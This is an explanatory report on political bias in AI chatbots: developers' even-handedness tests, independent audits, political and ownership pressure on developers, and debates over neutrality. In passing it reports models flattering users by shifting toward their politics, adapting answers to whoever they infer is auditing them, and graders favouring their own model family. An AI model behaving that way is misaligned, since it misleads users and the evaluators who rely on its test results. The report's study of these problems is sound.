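OpenAI's researchers identified these faults by analysing how its models answered about 500 test questions they had written, five on each of 100 topics. Their wording ranges from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. On immigration, one question is about why the country funds "racist border militarization", and another begins "Our country is being invaded". ChatGPT is allowed to mirror the user's tone, but its reasoning, coverage and facts should stay neutral.

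Another model, GPT-5 thinking, grades the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. OpenAI wrote reference answers that meet the Model Spec's standard and used them to check the scores while refining the grader's instructions.

The last step is to change the model. OpenAI mentions training only briefly, but Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes it in some detail. During training, Anthropic rewards the model for answers that more closely match a set of written character traits. One trait is answering so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Anthropic also puts instructions on even-handedness in the system prompt for its own app. Businesses that build on Claude don't have to follow the same standard.

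Some of these traits are debatable. One has Claude say that it is "not my place to push humans to challenge their perspectives". But Anthropic also wants Claude to be accurate, and a user who believes something false about an election may take a plain correction as such a push.

Training a model to do well on a test also makes the test less informative. If a developer trains a model to avoid a list of faults, its score will probably improve, but unlisted faults may be as common as before.

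### The same answers under three definitions

An invented example shows how much the definition matters. A city raises its minimum wage, and over the next year restaurant workers' pay rises by 9% while the number of restaurant jobs falls by 2%. One user asks a chatbot for the case in favour of the rise:

> Restaurant workers' pay rose by 9%, which helped families with rent and food. Staff who earn more also tend to stay longer, so employers spend less on hiring. And the city lost no restaurant jobs.

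Another user asks for the case against it:

> Restaurant jobs fell by 2% in the year after the rise. Workers who lost their jobs gained nothing from higher pay.

| Definition of fairness | Case for the rise | Case against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal length | 35 words | 21 words | Biased towards the rise |
| Equal refusal | Answered | Answered | No bias |
| Factual accuracy | One false claim | No false claims | Unequal, but the direction is debatable |

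The false claim about jobs gives supporters of the rise another argument, but it could embarrass a supporter who repeats it in a debate. People could reasonably disagree about which side the chatbot has favoured.

A developer that measured only length and refusals could even out the two answers by deleting the sentence about staff who stay longer. The answers would then have 20 and 21 words, but the false claim would make up a bigger share of the first one.

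OpenAI's list of five faults would probably catch none of this, because both users asked for a one-sided case and the list doesn't include inaccuracy. Anthropic's test might give the pair a lower score because it compares the depth and evidence of the two answers, but it doesn't score accuracy separately either. Both companies say they want accurate answers, but a good score on their bias tests doesn't show that a model gives them.

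Combining bias with other failures in one score makes political slant hard to measure. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that Forum AI had put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots. Their answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time", and nearly 36% contained a factual error. An answer with a poor source counts as a failure even if it treats both parties fairly, so the 90% figure is weak evidence of political slant.

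### What happens when a chatbot has to choose

The easiest way to check chatbots for slant is to ask them one question. The researchers behind the Missouri complaint did this when they had chatbots rank five presidents. A questionnaire is better because it covers many topics, and researchers can repeat it later with the same wording.

For Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers gave seven chatbots the 62-item Political Compass Test and a 16-question quiz from the Pew Research Center. They asked each question three times in new chats and recorded the most common answer. If a chatbot declined to choose, they repeated the instruction up to five times.

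Most of the mainstream chatbots answered after being pressed once or twice, and they scored left of centre. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept refusing. When Sonnet 4.5 did pick an option, it sometimes explained that the choice was arbitrary and made only because the researchers insisted, so such an answer is poor evidence of a political view. Gab's Arya, a chatbot designed to be conservative, scored on the far right in both quizzes but gave inconsistent answers to 42.5% of the questions.

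Forced choices can still reveal a strong tendency. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report on a test by the design studio Convovo. The studio asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them not to hedge. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97% of its answers, and Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92%. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts. OpenAI objected that Convovo had used its developer interface, and said the results do not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

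The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) supports OpenAI's objection. Princeton researchers had 160 users in five states ask ChatGPT about the midterms from their own accounts. Only two of its 576 answers to questions about how to vote contained an outright recommendation.

But the Princeton researchers also found a slant that a test without user accounts would miss. Each participant asked the questions twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off. With memory on, the answers moved towards the participant's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The effect is small, and the results are preliminary. The shift came from what the answers emphasised, since their sources and tone hardly changed.

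People rarely ask for the kind of verdict that Convovo demanded. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) estimated that users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude. The company's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that such requests were much more common for judicial races and ballot measures than for prominent contests. A model's hidden preference may therefore matter most in races where voters know least about the candidates.

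### Asking both parties to judge

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall let users decide what counted as slanted. They gave 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed Americans pairs of anonymised answers. They collected 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

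Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that users saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted, about four times as much as Google's. They put xAI's models second, while Google's and DeepSeek's were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. This agreement is the study's main strength, since a complaint from one party might reflect only that party's expectations.

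The researchers also found that instructing a model to be neutral made its answers seem less slanted, and that users trusted those answers more. A company could therefore have a commercial reason to make its chatbot more neutral even if no politician had complained.

Hall acknowledges that users can perceive a true answer as biased or a false one as neutral. This probably affected the results less than it would have on vaccines or election fraud, because the questions mostly concerned trade-offs between values, such as whether to keep the death penalty. The ratings also depend on who gives them. Americans in 2025 judged the answers by American politics, and the political center is different in other countries.

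A model can write balanced essays and still pick the same party whenever it is forbidden to hedge. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study that compared about 148,000 texts by six models on 107 political issues with the positions of the Swedish parties. The models favoured no single party and usually ended up near the middle, except for Grok, which deviated on migration, crime and gender. GPT's texts were mostly neutral, although GPT-6.1 Sol nearly always chose Democrats in Convovo's test. The models were given different tasks in the two tests, which also covered different countries.

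Slant may also appear in tasks where a model expresses no political opinions. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models classifying news articles often labelled neutral ones as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of "Far Left" content but only 2.0% of "Far Right" content. A news filter built on such a model could misjudge publishers even if the model answered questions about their politics fairly.

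### How OpenAI and Anthropic graded themselves

OpenAI published its results on 9 October 2025. Its older models, GPT-4o and o3, had worst-case scores of 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models reduced bias scores by about 30%. They did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions but showed moderate bias on angry ones. Angry liberal questions made the answers less objective than angry conservative ones did.

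These numbers are hard to interpret. Even OpenAI's reference answers did not score zero, so some of what the grader counts as bias may be unavoidable. The company also estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of political bias, but most people use ChatGPT for things other than politics. If 5% of answers concerned politics, 0.01% of all answers would equal one in 500 political answers. OpenAI also left web search out of the test, although the sites a chatbot finds can slant its answer. In Convovo's test, 39% of Grok's answers drew on search results that included a Christian conservative voter guide.

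Anthropic followed on 13 November with a paired-prompt test, which sends a model matching requests from opposing political sides and compares the answers. For example, the test might have a model write one essay in favour of the Democrats' health policy and another in favour of the Republicans'. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with tasks including essays, stories, jokes and analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the two answers in each pair were equally helpful, detailed and well supported.

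| Model | Even-handedness score | System prompt in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | None |
| Grok 4 | 96% | xAI's |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Anthropic's |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Anthropic's |
| GPT-5 | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Meta's |

Claude was tested with a system prompt that included instructions on political even-handedness, while GPT-5 was tested without a system prompt. Anthropic says such prompts can make an appreciable difference, so GPT-5's score may understate how even-handed ChatGPT was.

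The test also scored how often a model acknowledged the other side's arguments. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. It isn't obvious how high this figure should be. Someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want it full of caveats, and leaving them out may be fair if a user on the other side gets an equally forceful essay.

OpenAI and Anthropic each used one of their own models to grade their models' answers for bias. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that some studies have found model graders favouring longer answers and models from their own family. OpenAI compared only its own models, but the grader, GPT-5 thinking, was one of them and may have preferred answers that resembled its own. Anthropic had more to gain from a grader that favoured Claude because it was comparing Claude with competitors' models, but its grader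 scored Gemini and Grok slightly higher.

Anthropic checked its results with other graders. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 agreed about even-handedness on 92% of pairs, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. But chance could account for much of the models' agreement. If two graders each called 90% of pairs even-handed at random, they would agree 82% of the time. The models may also make the same mistakes, such as taking a left-leaning description for a neutral one, because they learned from much of the same text.

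The graders disagreed most about Llama. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted pairs of answers in which one merely called the issue complex without doing what the user had asked, or in which one side got the more persuasive answer. Sonnet 4.5 gave such pairs lower scores. Llama's low score therefore partly reflects a stricter standard of fairness, though that standard seems closer to what most people would want.

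Neither company's headline score shows which side a model favours. Llama could have scored 66% by favouring the left, the right, or each on different topics. People therefore can't use such a score to check whether complaints about left-wing bias are right.

Brookings criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic for a lack of transparency. The criticism is more justified for OpenAI, which had not given outsiders a way to reproduce its test, than for Anthropic, which published its questions and its instructions to the grader.

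### The latest scores

Anthropic has kept reporting results for new models. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), published in April, gave scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, from September, described the new model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. In October, the company reported 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

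A score of 99% leaves little room for improvement, so the test may no longer distinguish good models from better ones. The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site, looked for the number of pairs, the grader and the margin of error behind the October figure and found none of them. Its article *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) also describes the site's own test, in which a judge from outside Anthropic rated two of the Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. That is broadly consistent with Anthropic's result, but 36 pairs are too few to tell 99% from 95%.

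OpenAI has published less. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated two weeks before the midterms, repeats the company's commitment to neutrality and cites the 2025 test but gives no new scores. No results from that test seem to be public for the GPT-6 models.

Outside review would help more than another high score from a developer. Anthropic said in April that it was working with three organisations, including The Future of Free Speech and the Foundation for American Innovation, on a broader review of how its models handle free expression.

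### Why the tests appeared when they did

Both companies published their tests after President Trump's July 2025 order on neutral AI for federal agencies. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted that companies still did not know how to show that they complied. A published test score gave them some evidence to offer, and Vought's December memorandum then let agencies ask vendors for such results.

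On 14 October David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of scaring people to win regulation that suited it. He later accused it of trying to bring in "woke AI" through state laws. Dario Amodei publicly defended the company that month, and Anthropic published its even-handedness test three weeks after his statement. Fortune (2025) reported that the test came as the administration intensified its campaign against "woke AI".

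Neither company gave politics as its reason. OpenAI said ChatGPT is useful for learning only if people trust it to be objective, and called the test the result of a "months-long effort", which could have started before or after the July order. Anthropic said it wanted people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair and trustworthy. A company with that aim would want to answer a public accusation of bias, so its stated reason doesn't rule out political pressure.

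Anthropic's earlier work suggests that Sacks did not start its effort to make Claude politically even-handed. The company says it had trained Claude on traits related to even-handedness since early 2024, before Trump returned to office, and had reported political bias results for each model since February 2025. Sacks's attack can explain the timing and prominence of the November post much better than it can explain the training. Most of his criticism also concerned Anthropic's position on regulation, which no test of Claude's answers could address.

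Meta made the most direct concession to conservative critics. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it wrote that all leading language models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics, and blamed the training data available on the internet. It said it wanted Llama to explain both sides of a dispute. Meta reported that Llama 4 refused less than 2% of questions on debated topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3, and gave answers with a strong political lean half as often, at a rate comparable to Grok's.

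Grok was an odd model to use for comparison, since Americans from both parties rated xAI's models the second most left-leaning the following month. Llama 4 also did badly in Anthropic's test, where it refused 9% of requests, more than any other model. Meta and Anthropic used different questions and definitions, so both sets of results may be right. But Meta chose the measure behind its claim, and a competitor's test did not support that claim.

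The timing suggests that Meta was responding to the new administration. It had relaxed its moderation rules in January, and Mark Zuckerberg had apologised, according to Brookings, for "too many mistakes and too much censorship". The statement about Llama came before both the July order and Robby Starbuck's lawsuit, so neither can have caused it. Meta may have been complying in advance, though it could also have believed its claim about its training data, a claim that much of the research supports.

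### When the owner is the one complaining

Elon Musk can change Grok directly because he controls the company that makes it, so his politics are a source of pressure from inside. In July 2025 a user on X asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised, "Will fix in the morning." Brookings reports that a new version of Grok appeared the next day and answered the same question with "sub-replacement fertility rates".

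Few cases in this field have such clear evidence of cause. Musk said publicly that he disliked one of Grok's answers and would change it, and within a day the answer changed to one of his favourite concerns. A single answer can vary by chance, but The New York Times also asked the May and July versions of Grok a set of political questions. The July version's answers were further to the right on more than half of them, especially those about government and the economy.

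It is less clear which layer of the system xAI changed. Brookings thinks fine-tuning was the most likely cause. xAI's overnight fix for one answer suggests a change to the system prompt instead, since new training usually takes longer. That May, xAI had blamed Grok's "white genocide" remarks on an unauthorised edit to the prompt and had then begun publishing its prompts. The July prompt included the line about "politically incorrect" claims that xAI removed after Grok praised Hitler. The company was also releasing a new model, Grok 4, at about the same time, so new training and edited prompts may both have contributed to the broader shift.

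A developer can move a model a long way on some measures without moving it on others, and Grok did not become consistently conservative. In the Brookings study, it had moved to the right on the Political Compass Test since 2024, but Pew's quiz still classed it as an "establishment liberal". A few months after Musk's fix, it also scored 96% on Anthropic's test, which rewards a model for helping both sides equally well, and it refused almost no requests. By autumn 2026, newer versions stood out to the right of other models in Convovo's test and differed from them in the Swedish study.

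### Whether other models have moved

The Brookings researchers copied the wording of a 2024 study by David Rozado to compare the results. They found no evidence that mainstream chatbots other than Grok had become meaningfully more conservative as politics in Washington changed. When those chatbots answered, their responses still leaned left.

That finding is limited because three answers per question leave a lot of room for chance, and a quiz would not detect a change in how a chatbot writes an essay or describes a politician. The finding also came too early to show the effects of the 2026 purchasing rules. Convovo's test suggests that OpenAI's models still had a strong Democratic preference in October 2026 when they had to choose, but nobody seems to have run the same test on the company's older models.

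Sarah Cen and colleagues at MIT came closer to a study that could detect a response to pressure. They put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost every day through the 2024 campaign and collected more than 16 million answers, according to Fortune (2025). With daily answers, researchers can see whether a change came before or after a threat, and whether it coincided with the release of a new model. But the study ended in November 2024, before the attacks on "woke AI" became federal policy. To use those answers as a baseline, researchers would have to repeat the questions now.

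The improvements that OpenAI and Anthropic reported are consistent with the Brookings result. The companies measured how fairly their chatbots treat users with different views, while Brookings measured which options the chatbots themselves chose. A company could make its chatbot treat users more fairly without changing those choices, particularly if it trained the model not to share its opinions.

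Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the quiz questions far more often than Sonnet 4 had, and Brookings suspected that Anthropic had added safeguards. Sacks's accusation was not the cause, because Anthropic released the model on 29 September, two weeks before he made it. Someone who knew only about the accusation and the November test might still conclude that the company had backed down. The July order could have played a part, as could the traits that Anthropic had been using since 2024.

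Comparing a threatened company with an unthreatened one is also difficult, because the July order applied to every developer that wanted to sell language models to the US government. The best available comparison may be with the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek, since neither depends much on federal contracts. If American models moved to the right after July 2025 and their models did not, American politics would become a more likely explanation. Even then, the cause might be American customers who wanted a more neutral chatbot.

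## Who effectively sets the values of AI systems

Developers make most of the choices that give an AI system its values, but politicians, regulators, publishers and one owner have changed some of those choices. The table compares 14 such attempts, but it cannot show how often pressure works, because threats that succeed in private and letters that companies ignore rarely become public.

| Who pressed whom | Lever | Legal result | Change in the system | Evidence that pressure caused it |
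|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican committees and senators on Google, 2022 | Election law complaint and a proposed bill | Complaint dismissed 6–0 | Campaign mail could skip Gmail's spam filter for a few months | Fairly strong |
| Republican National Committee on Google, 2022–26 | Lawsuit | Lost at every stage | The committee says its mail stopped going to spam once it sued | Weak |
| FTC chairman on Google, 2025 | Letter threatening enforcement | No case announced | Gmail stopped using SURBL's blocklist | Strong |
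| Missouri's attorney general on four companies, 2025 | Consumer protection letters | No known lawsuit | None known | None |
| Senator Blackburn on Google, 2025 | Letter alleging defamation | No known case | Google removed Gemma from one website | Fairly strong |
| Trump administration on AI vendors, 2025–26 | Purchasing rules | In force, with softer contract terms | Developers published neutrality tests; no known change in the models | Weak |
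| Pentagon on Anthropic, 2026 | Contract terms, then a blacklist | One ruling for each side | None known; Anthropic kept its two limits | None |
| BBC on Apple, 2024–25 | Complaint | No legal action | Apple suspended news summaries | Fairly strong |
| Robby Starbuck on Meta, 2025 | Defamation lawsuit | Settlement | Starbuck gained an advisory role; no measured change in Meta AI | Strong for the role, weak for the model |
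| Publishers and a UK regulator on Google, 2025–26 | Competition rules | Binding requirement | Google agreed to new controls for publishers | Strong |
| China's government on Chinese developers | Content rules and the power to suspend services | In force | Models refuse many political questions | Strong |
| An Indian minister on Google, 2024 | Accusation of lawbreaking | No known case | Google corrected an answer about Modi | Fairly strong |
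| Turkish prosecutors on xAI, 2025 | Court order | About 50 posts blocked | xAI also changed Grok's instructions | Strong for the posts, weak for the instructions |
| Elon Musk on xAI, 2025 | Ownership | None needed | Grok's answer changed within a day | Very strong |

### Are politicians a convenient excuse?

Developers may be using politics as cover for changes they already wanted to make. Several changes match plans the companies already had. Anthropic had trained Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, and Google had announced limits on election answers before it quarrelled with India's government.

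Companies rarely blame politicians for these decisions, as they would if they wanted an excuse. Google referred only to unnamed "concerns" when it proposed the Gmail pilot, and Meta attributed its models' leanings to text from the internet. Google also dropped SURBL's blocklist after publicly explaining why WinRed was on it, so it doesn't seem to have been following its own plan. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that AI companies reacted to Trump's purchasing order by tuning their models against neutrality tests. The timing fits OpenAI and Anthropic, but the paper cites only the companies' own publications as support.

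Models seem to show some political behaviour that their developers did not plan and nobody demanded. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations, most of them with users who revealed a randomly assigned political identity before asking a question. On abortion, Grok 4.3 adapted its answers to conservatives but not to liberals, which might be expected because its developer had promised a less progressive chatbot. GPT-5.5 adapted to everyone. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position for 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, although it did not move towards their views. Anthropic says it wants to treat both sides alike, and no conservative had asked for this difference in treatment.

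### Organised parties and scattered users

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little to lose. Suppose looser spam filtering wastes 10 cents' worth of time for each of 100 million users, or $10 million in total, and earns political campaigns $5 million. The users lose twice as much as the campaigns gain. But each user has little reason to hire a lawyer over 10 cents and would benefit from a successful protest without joining it, while the campaigns already have lawyers.

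This describes the Gmail pilot fairly well. Many private citizens wrote to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) to oppose the plan, but the campaigns still got their exemption. It also fits the federal contract terms, which a fairly small number of companies persuaded the government to soften.

However, users can influence these systems without organising. Each spam report helps Gmail judge a sender, and chatbot developers collect ratings in the same way. Clicking a button takes almost no effort, so Olson's problem hardly arises. As Timoneda explains, raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings teaches a model to agree with its users. Unorganised users may have unintentionally changed chatbots' behaviour more than any senator has.

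Olson's theory is also better at explaining who complains than who wins. The Republican Party was just as well organised when it lost in court as when the FTC took up its complaint.

### Does the largest threat win?

Developers seem to yield to whoever can hurt them most. Google fought the lawsuit for more than three years but dropped SURBL's list 18 days after the FTC's letter. China can suspend a chatbot, and Chinese models refuse political questions far more often than foreign models do. British publishers got a binding rule because a regulator had the power to impose one.

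Anthropic is the clearest counterexample, because it refused to give up its last two limits even though it estimated that the government's ban could cost it billions of dollars. Apple suspended its summaries even though the BBC could threaten it with little more than embarrassment.

The theory works better if it compares the threat with what the company would lose by giving in. Apple and Google gave up features they could easily do without, while Anthropic would have abandoned a commitment its chief executive had publicly defended. But the theory can then explain any outcome if a refusal counts as proof that the company valued its principle more than the money. It can predict outcomes only if it counts just the losses outsiders can estimate beforehand, such as engineering time and sales, and by that measure Anthropic should have given in.

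### Visible answers and hidden training

Pressure may also affect only the outputs that people can see and complain about. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, rate changes to prompts and filters as the easiest way to steer a model but also the most superficial. Most of the changes in the table were easy to make and left the underlying model unchanged.

Most models' political leanings seem to have changed less than their visible answers. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in 20 role-play scenarios and found that seven leaned left. Grok leaned slightly right on average, but its scores varied too much for the result to be statistically significant.

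Timoneda suggests why some unequal treatment by chatbots escapes attention. A user can quote a partisan answer or a refusal, but cannot see that the chatbot treated somebody else differently. Few people will therefore complain about unequal treatment, so a developer has less reason to correct it.

China is the main exception to this explanation, because its rules cover training. Ball and Hackemann report that the Communist Party's newspaper developed a "mainstream values corpus" as safe training material. Meta also seems to have changed how it trained Llama 4. The evidence is also biased, because outsiders mostly study outputs and so would find most of the influence there even if pressure had also changed the training.

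Two factors explain most of the table: how much developers would lose by giving in and how visible the output is. Olson's theory also helps explain who is likely to complain. The idea that politics is an excuse explains the least.

### Capture or accountability?

Ball and Hackemann fear that powerful people will capture AI systems. The methods that stop a model from explaining how to make a bomb can also stop it from discussing the Tiananmen Square massacre, so better alignment methods help censors too. Ball and Hackemann call it misuse when someone uses these methods to violate internationally recognised human rights, or to serve a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or contest the decision. China's restrictions meet the first condition, Musk's changes to Grok arguably meet the second, and correcting a false headline meets neither.

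They also worry that the strictest government could set the rules for everyone, because regional versions of a model are expensive. The evidence for this is mixed, since even Google's models differed widely in the Oversight Board's study.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that anyone with enough influence can get a political slogan added to a constitution or a prompt, and that the model has no reliable way to separate the slogan from the value behind it. GSA's first draft contract, which called diversity, equity and inclusion a "dogma", shows how easily this can happen.

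The case for outside pressure is that nobody elected the developers. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) separates alignment from legitimacy. A system may do exactly what its developer intended, but the people affected by its decisions can still ask what gave the developer the right to choose those decisions. Officials have sometimes raised real problems. Gemma generated a fabricated accusation against Blackburn, and Google never fully explained to the FEC why its filter had treated the parties so differently.

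Noble and Tsukayama (2026) reply in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth". This objection is strong when an official wants particular answers, but weaker when one asks a company to explain a measured gap or correct a false accusation.

Philosophers have approached the same dispute by asking when a developer's values coerce anyone. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, imagine an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. Its user can still go to a shop or use another assistant, so the refusal is no more coercive than a vegan supermarket. It would become coercive if everyone had to shop through that assistant. They conclude that being able to choose among differently aligned systems can protect users even if experts, rather than the public,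 set each system's values.

Being able to switch products does less to protect people affected by a system that others use. A candidate cannot choose which email service voters use, and a person whom Google's AI falsely calls a murderer cannot move everyone else to another search engine. A government that imposes one rule on every developer also takes away users' alternatives, so by this reasoning it needs a better justification than a single company does.

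Letting the public choose the values also raises problems. Steingrüber and Baum point out that any vote needs rules, which some people may reasonably reject, and that the principles everyone accepts may be too vague to guide a system. They favour combining expert judgment with public input, at least for some uses. Schuster and Kilov, whose article the research group MINT summarised in *Paper in AI & Society* (2025), are more pessimistic, arguing that crowdsourcing, human ratings and written constitutions all fail to make morally controversial answers legitimate. Steingrüber and Baum answer that these are only techniques for putting values into a model. A dictator and a citizens' assembly could use the same technique, so its legitimacy depends on who chose the values and how.

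### Aligned with whom?

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot whether a mayor has ever taken bribes, and a court has convicted the mayor of doing so. The voter wants a frank answer, and the developer wants to avoid a libel suit. The mayor and the national government, which the mayor's party controls, want the chatbot to withhold the information, so no answer can satisfy all four.

*A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel, 2025) argues that the usual definitions of alignment, such as following human intentions or being helpful, honest and harmless, give too little guidance when several parties are involved. It proposes treating alignment as the fair treatment of claims. In the mayor's case, this would mean asking what each party is entitled to as well as what each wants. The voter has a good claim to accurate information, and the mayor has a good claim against false accusations, but neither the mayor nor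 the government has a good claim to silence about a conviction.

The government may not have a single view, as the FTC's objections to Colorado's law show. A developer that calls its system "aligned" therefore needs to say whom it is aligned with and on which question.

### Can a chatbot be politically neutral?

Many people who complain about bias say they want neutrality. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no system can fully achieve it. A moderate answer is itself a political position, and declining to answer favours whichever side is already stronger. Training data and human raters introduce biases, and even a model that is neutral on average can give slanted individual answers.

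*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) connects this to the philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished neutral procedures, neutral aims and neutral effects, and thought neutral effects were impossible. A chatbot that refuses to discuss any candidate follows the same procedure for all of them, and its developer may not intend to favor anyone. But the refusal will probably hurt an unknown challenger more than a famous incumbent.

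Fisher and colleagues still think developers can approximate neutrality, and they describe eight ways of doing so:

- refuse the request;
- give related information without answering directly;
- present every reasonable view;
- label a slanted answer as slanted;
- treat all users and political topics consistently;
- match each user's own politics;
- disclose the system's overall leanings;
- offer the public many systems with different politics.

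Each of these approaches has a drawback. For example, refusing leaves the user without help, and presenting every view can make a weak one look credible. Some also conflict with each other. GPT-5.5 matched its users' views on abortion, so it could not also give everyone the same answer.

Fisher and colleagues acknowledge one reply, which is that a narrower kind of neutrality may be possible. A developer could justify its rules without assuming that one way of life is best, as long as people accept a few basic values such as tolerance.

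Stray and colleagues instead define neutrality by approval. Imagine three answers to a question about gun control. Answer A is approved by 80% of gun control supporters and 40% of opponents, B by 65% of each side, and C by 50% of each side. C is ruled out because both sides prefer B. Supporters prefer A to B and opponents prefer B to A, so both answers are on what economists call the Pareto frontier. B is the neutral one because the two sides approve of it equally.

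They tested this idea with 7,434 Americans and 20 issues. The answer closest to their ideal most often had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about the trade-offs. The two sides' approval of these balanced answers differed by less than 5% on average. Approval was less than 10% lower for balanced answers than for answers that took the rater's side, so a developer that makes its chatbot more balanced may not annoy many users.

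The definition works only for questions about values, as Stray and colleagues intended. A chatbot that sought equal approval on who won the 2020 election might have to be vague about a fact. The neutral answer would also shift whenever one side changed its mind.

In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), senior experts settled on a flowchart that sorts requests by type and sets a different standard for each. This makes sense, since a request for a campaign speech calls for a different kind of answer from a question about a tax rate. The flowchart ends in a verdict of "approximate neutrality", covers only left and right so far, and leaves the choice of standards to experts.

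The argument that neutrality is impossible is a convincing reply to anyone who promises perfect neutrality. But outsiders can test a specific promise, such as that a system will write equally good essays for both parties. An official who demands neutrality without defining it can decide afterwards which version the company has violated.

### Making the pressure public

A public log of officials' requests to change AI systems would be most useful against private threats. None of the developers in these cases seems to publish one. The closest thing to a test of this idea was the FEC's procedure, which made Google describe its pilot publicly before launch but did not stop the pilot. A log would not restrain a president who attacks a company in public, as Trump did with Anthropic, and it could not record a threat that a company only expects.

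Published specifications help outsiders notice changes to a developer's stated rules. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that people can understand and debate a written constitution more easily than the choices of thousands of raters. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI describes its specification as a public reference point that people can criticise. For example, outsiders could find the line about "politically incorrect" claims in Grok's system prompts because xAI published them.

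A change log may not explain why a developer made a change. In February 2025, about three weeks after Trump returned to office, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a revision that emphasised "intellectual freedom". OpenAI credited outside feedback and its own research. The timing is consistent with both that explanation and anticipatory compliance. A log would be more useful if it listed any officials who had contacted the company about the revised passage.

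Specifications also leave gaps. Timoneda points out that neither OpenAI's Model Spec nor Anthropic's even-handedness post covers how a model should treat a user whose politics it has guessed. A published rule would not stop a government from demanding a different one.

### Audits and appeals

Independent audits are a good defence against weak accusations. Andrew Bailey would have had a harder time building a case on one ranking if auditors had asked the same question hundreds of times and published the results. Repeated audits could also reveal a change that a company made quietly after a threat, although they could not stop an owner or a government from ordering the change or show who had asked for it.

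Audits of political bias need careful interpretation. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models leaned left by default but moved right when the person asking appeared to be a conservative Republican. Shifts to the right were eight times as large as shifts to the left. The paper concludes that models adapt to whoever they infer is testing them. The shifts to the right may also have been larger because models that already lean left have more room to move right.

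A single average can also hide a change. Timoneda compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 and found that the newer model no longer adapted its abortion answers to liberals but still adapted them to conservatives, even though the average position barely moved. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that breaks down a model's leanings by topic, country and source. The label would be harder to turn into a slogan than a single score, though someone would still have to decide what it includes.

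An appeal channel would help people with a factual complaint, who now have to sue or find a sympathetic politician. Starbuck says he spent almost two years complaining to Google before he sued. A developer could accept evidence that a statement is false, correct the statement, and publish repeated tests from before and after the fix. Gmail's 2026 program offers suspended campaigns something similar, but no results seem to be public.

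Appeals would be less useful for judgments, such as where a president belongs in a ranking. Organised parties would probably file most appeals, as Olson's theory predicts, and a government could use them to remove embarrassing facts. Requiring evidence of an error would limit that risk, but it would not help against a law that bans true statements.

### Asking the public

Two developers have asked ordinary people what their models should do. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a project by Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project in which 1,002 US adults proposed rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on them. The organisers removed duplicate and unsuitable statements, leaving 275 statements.

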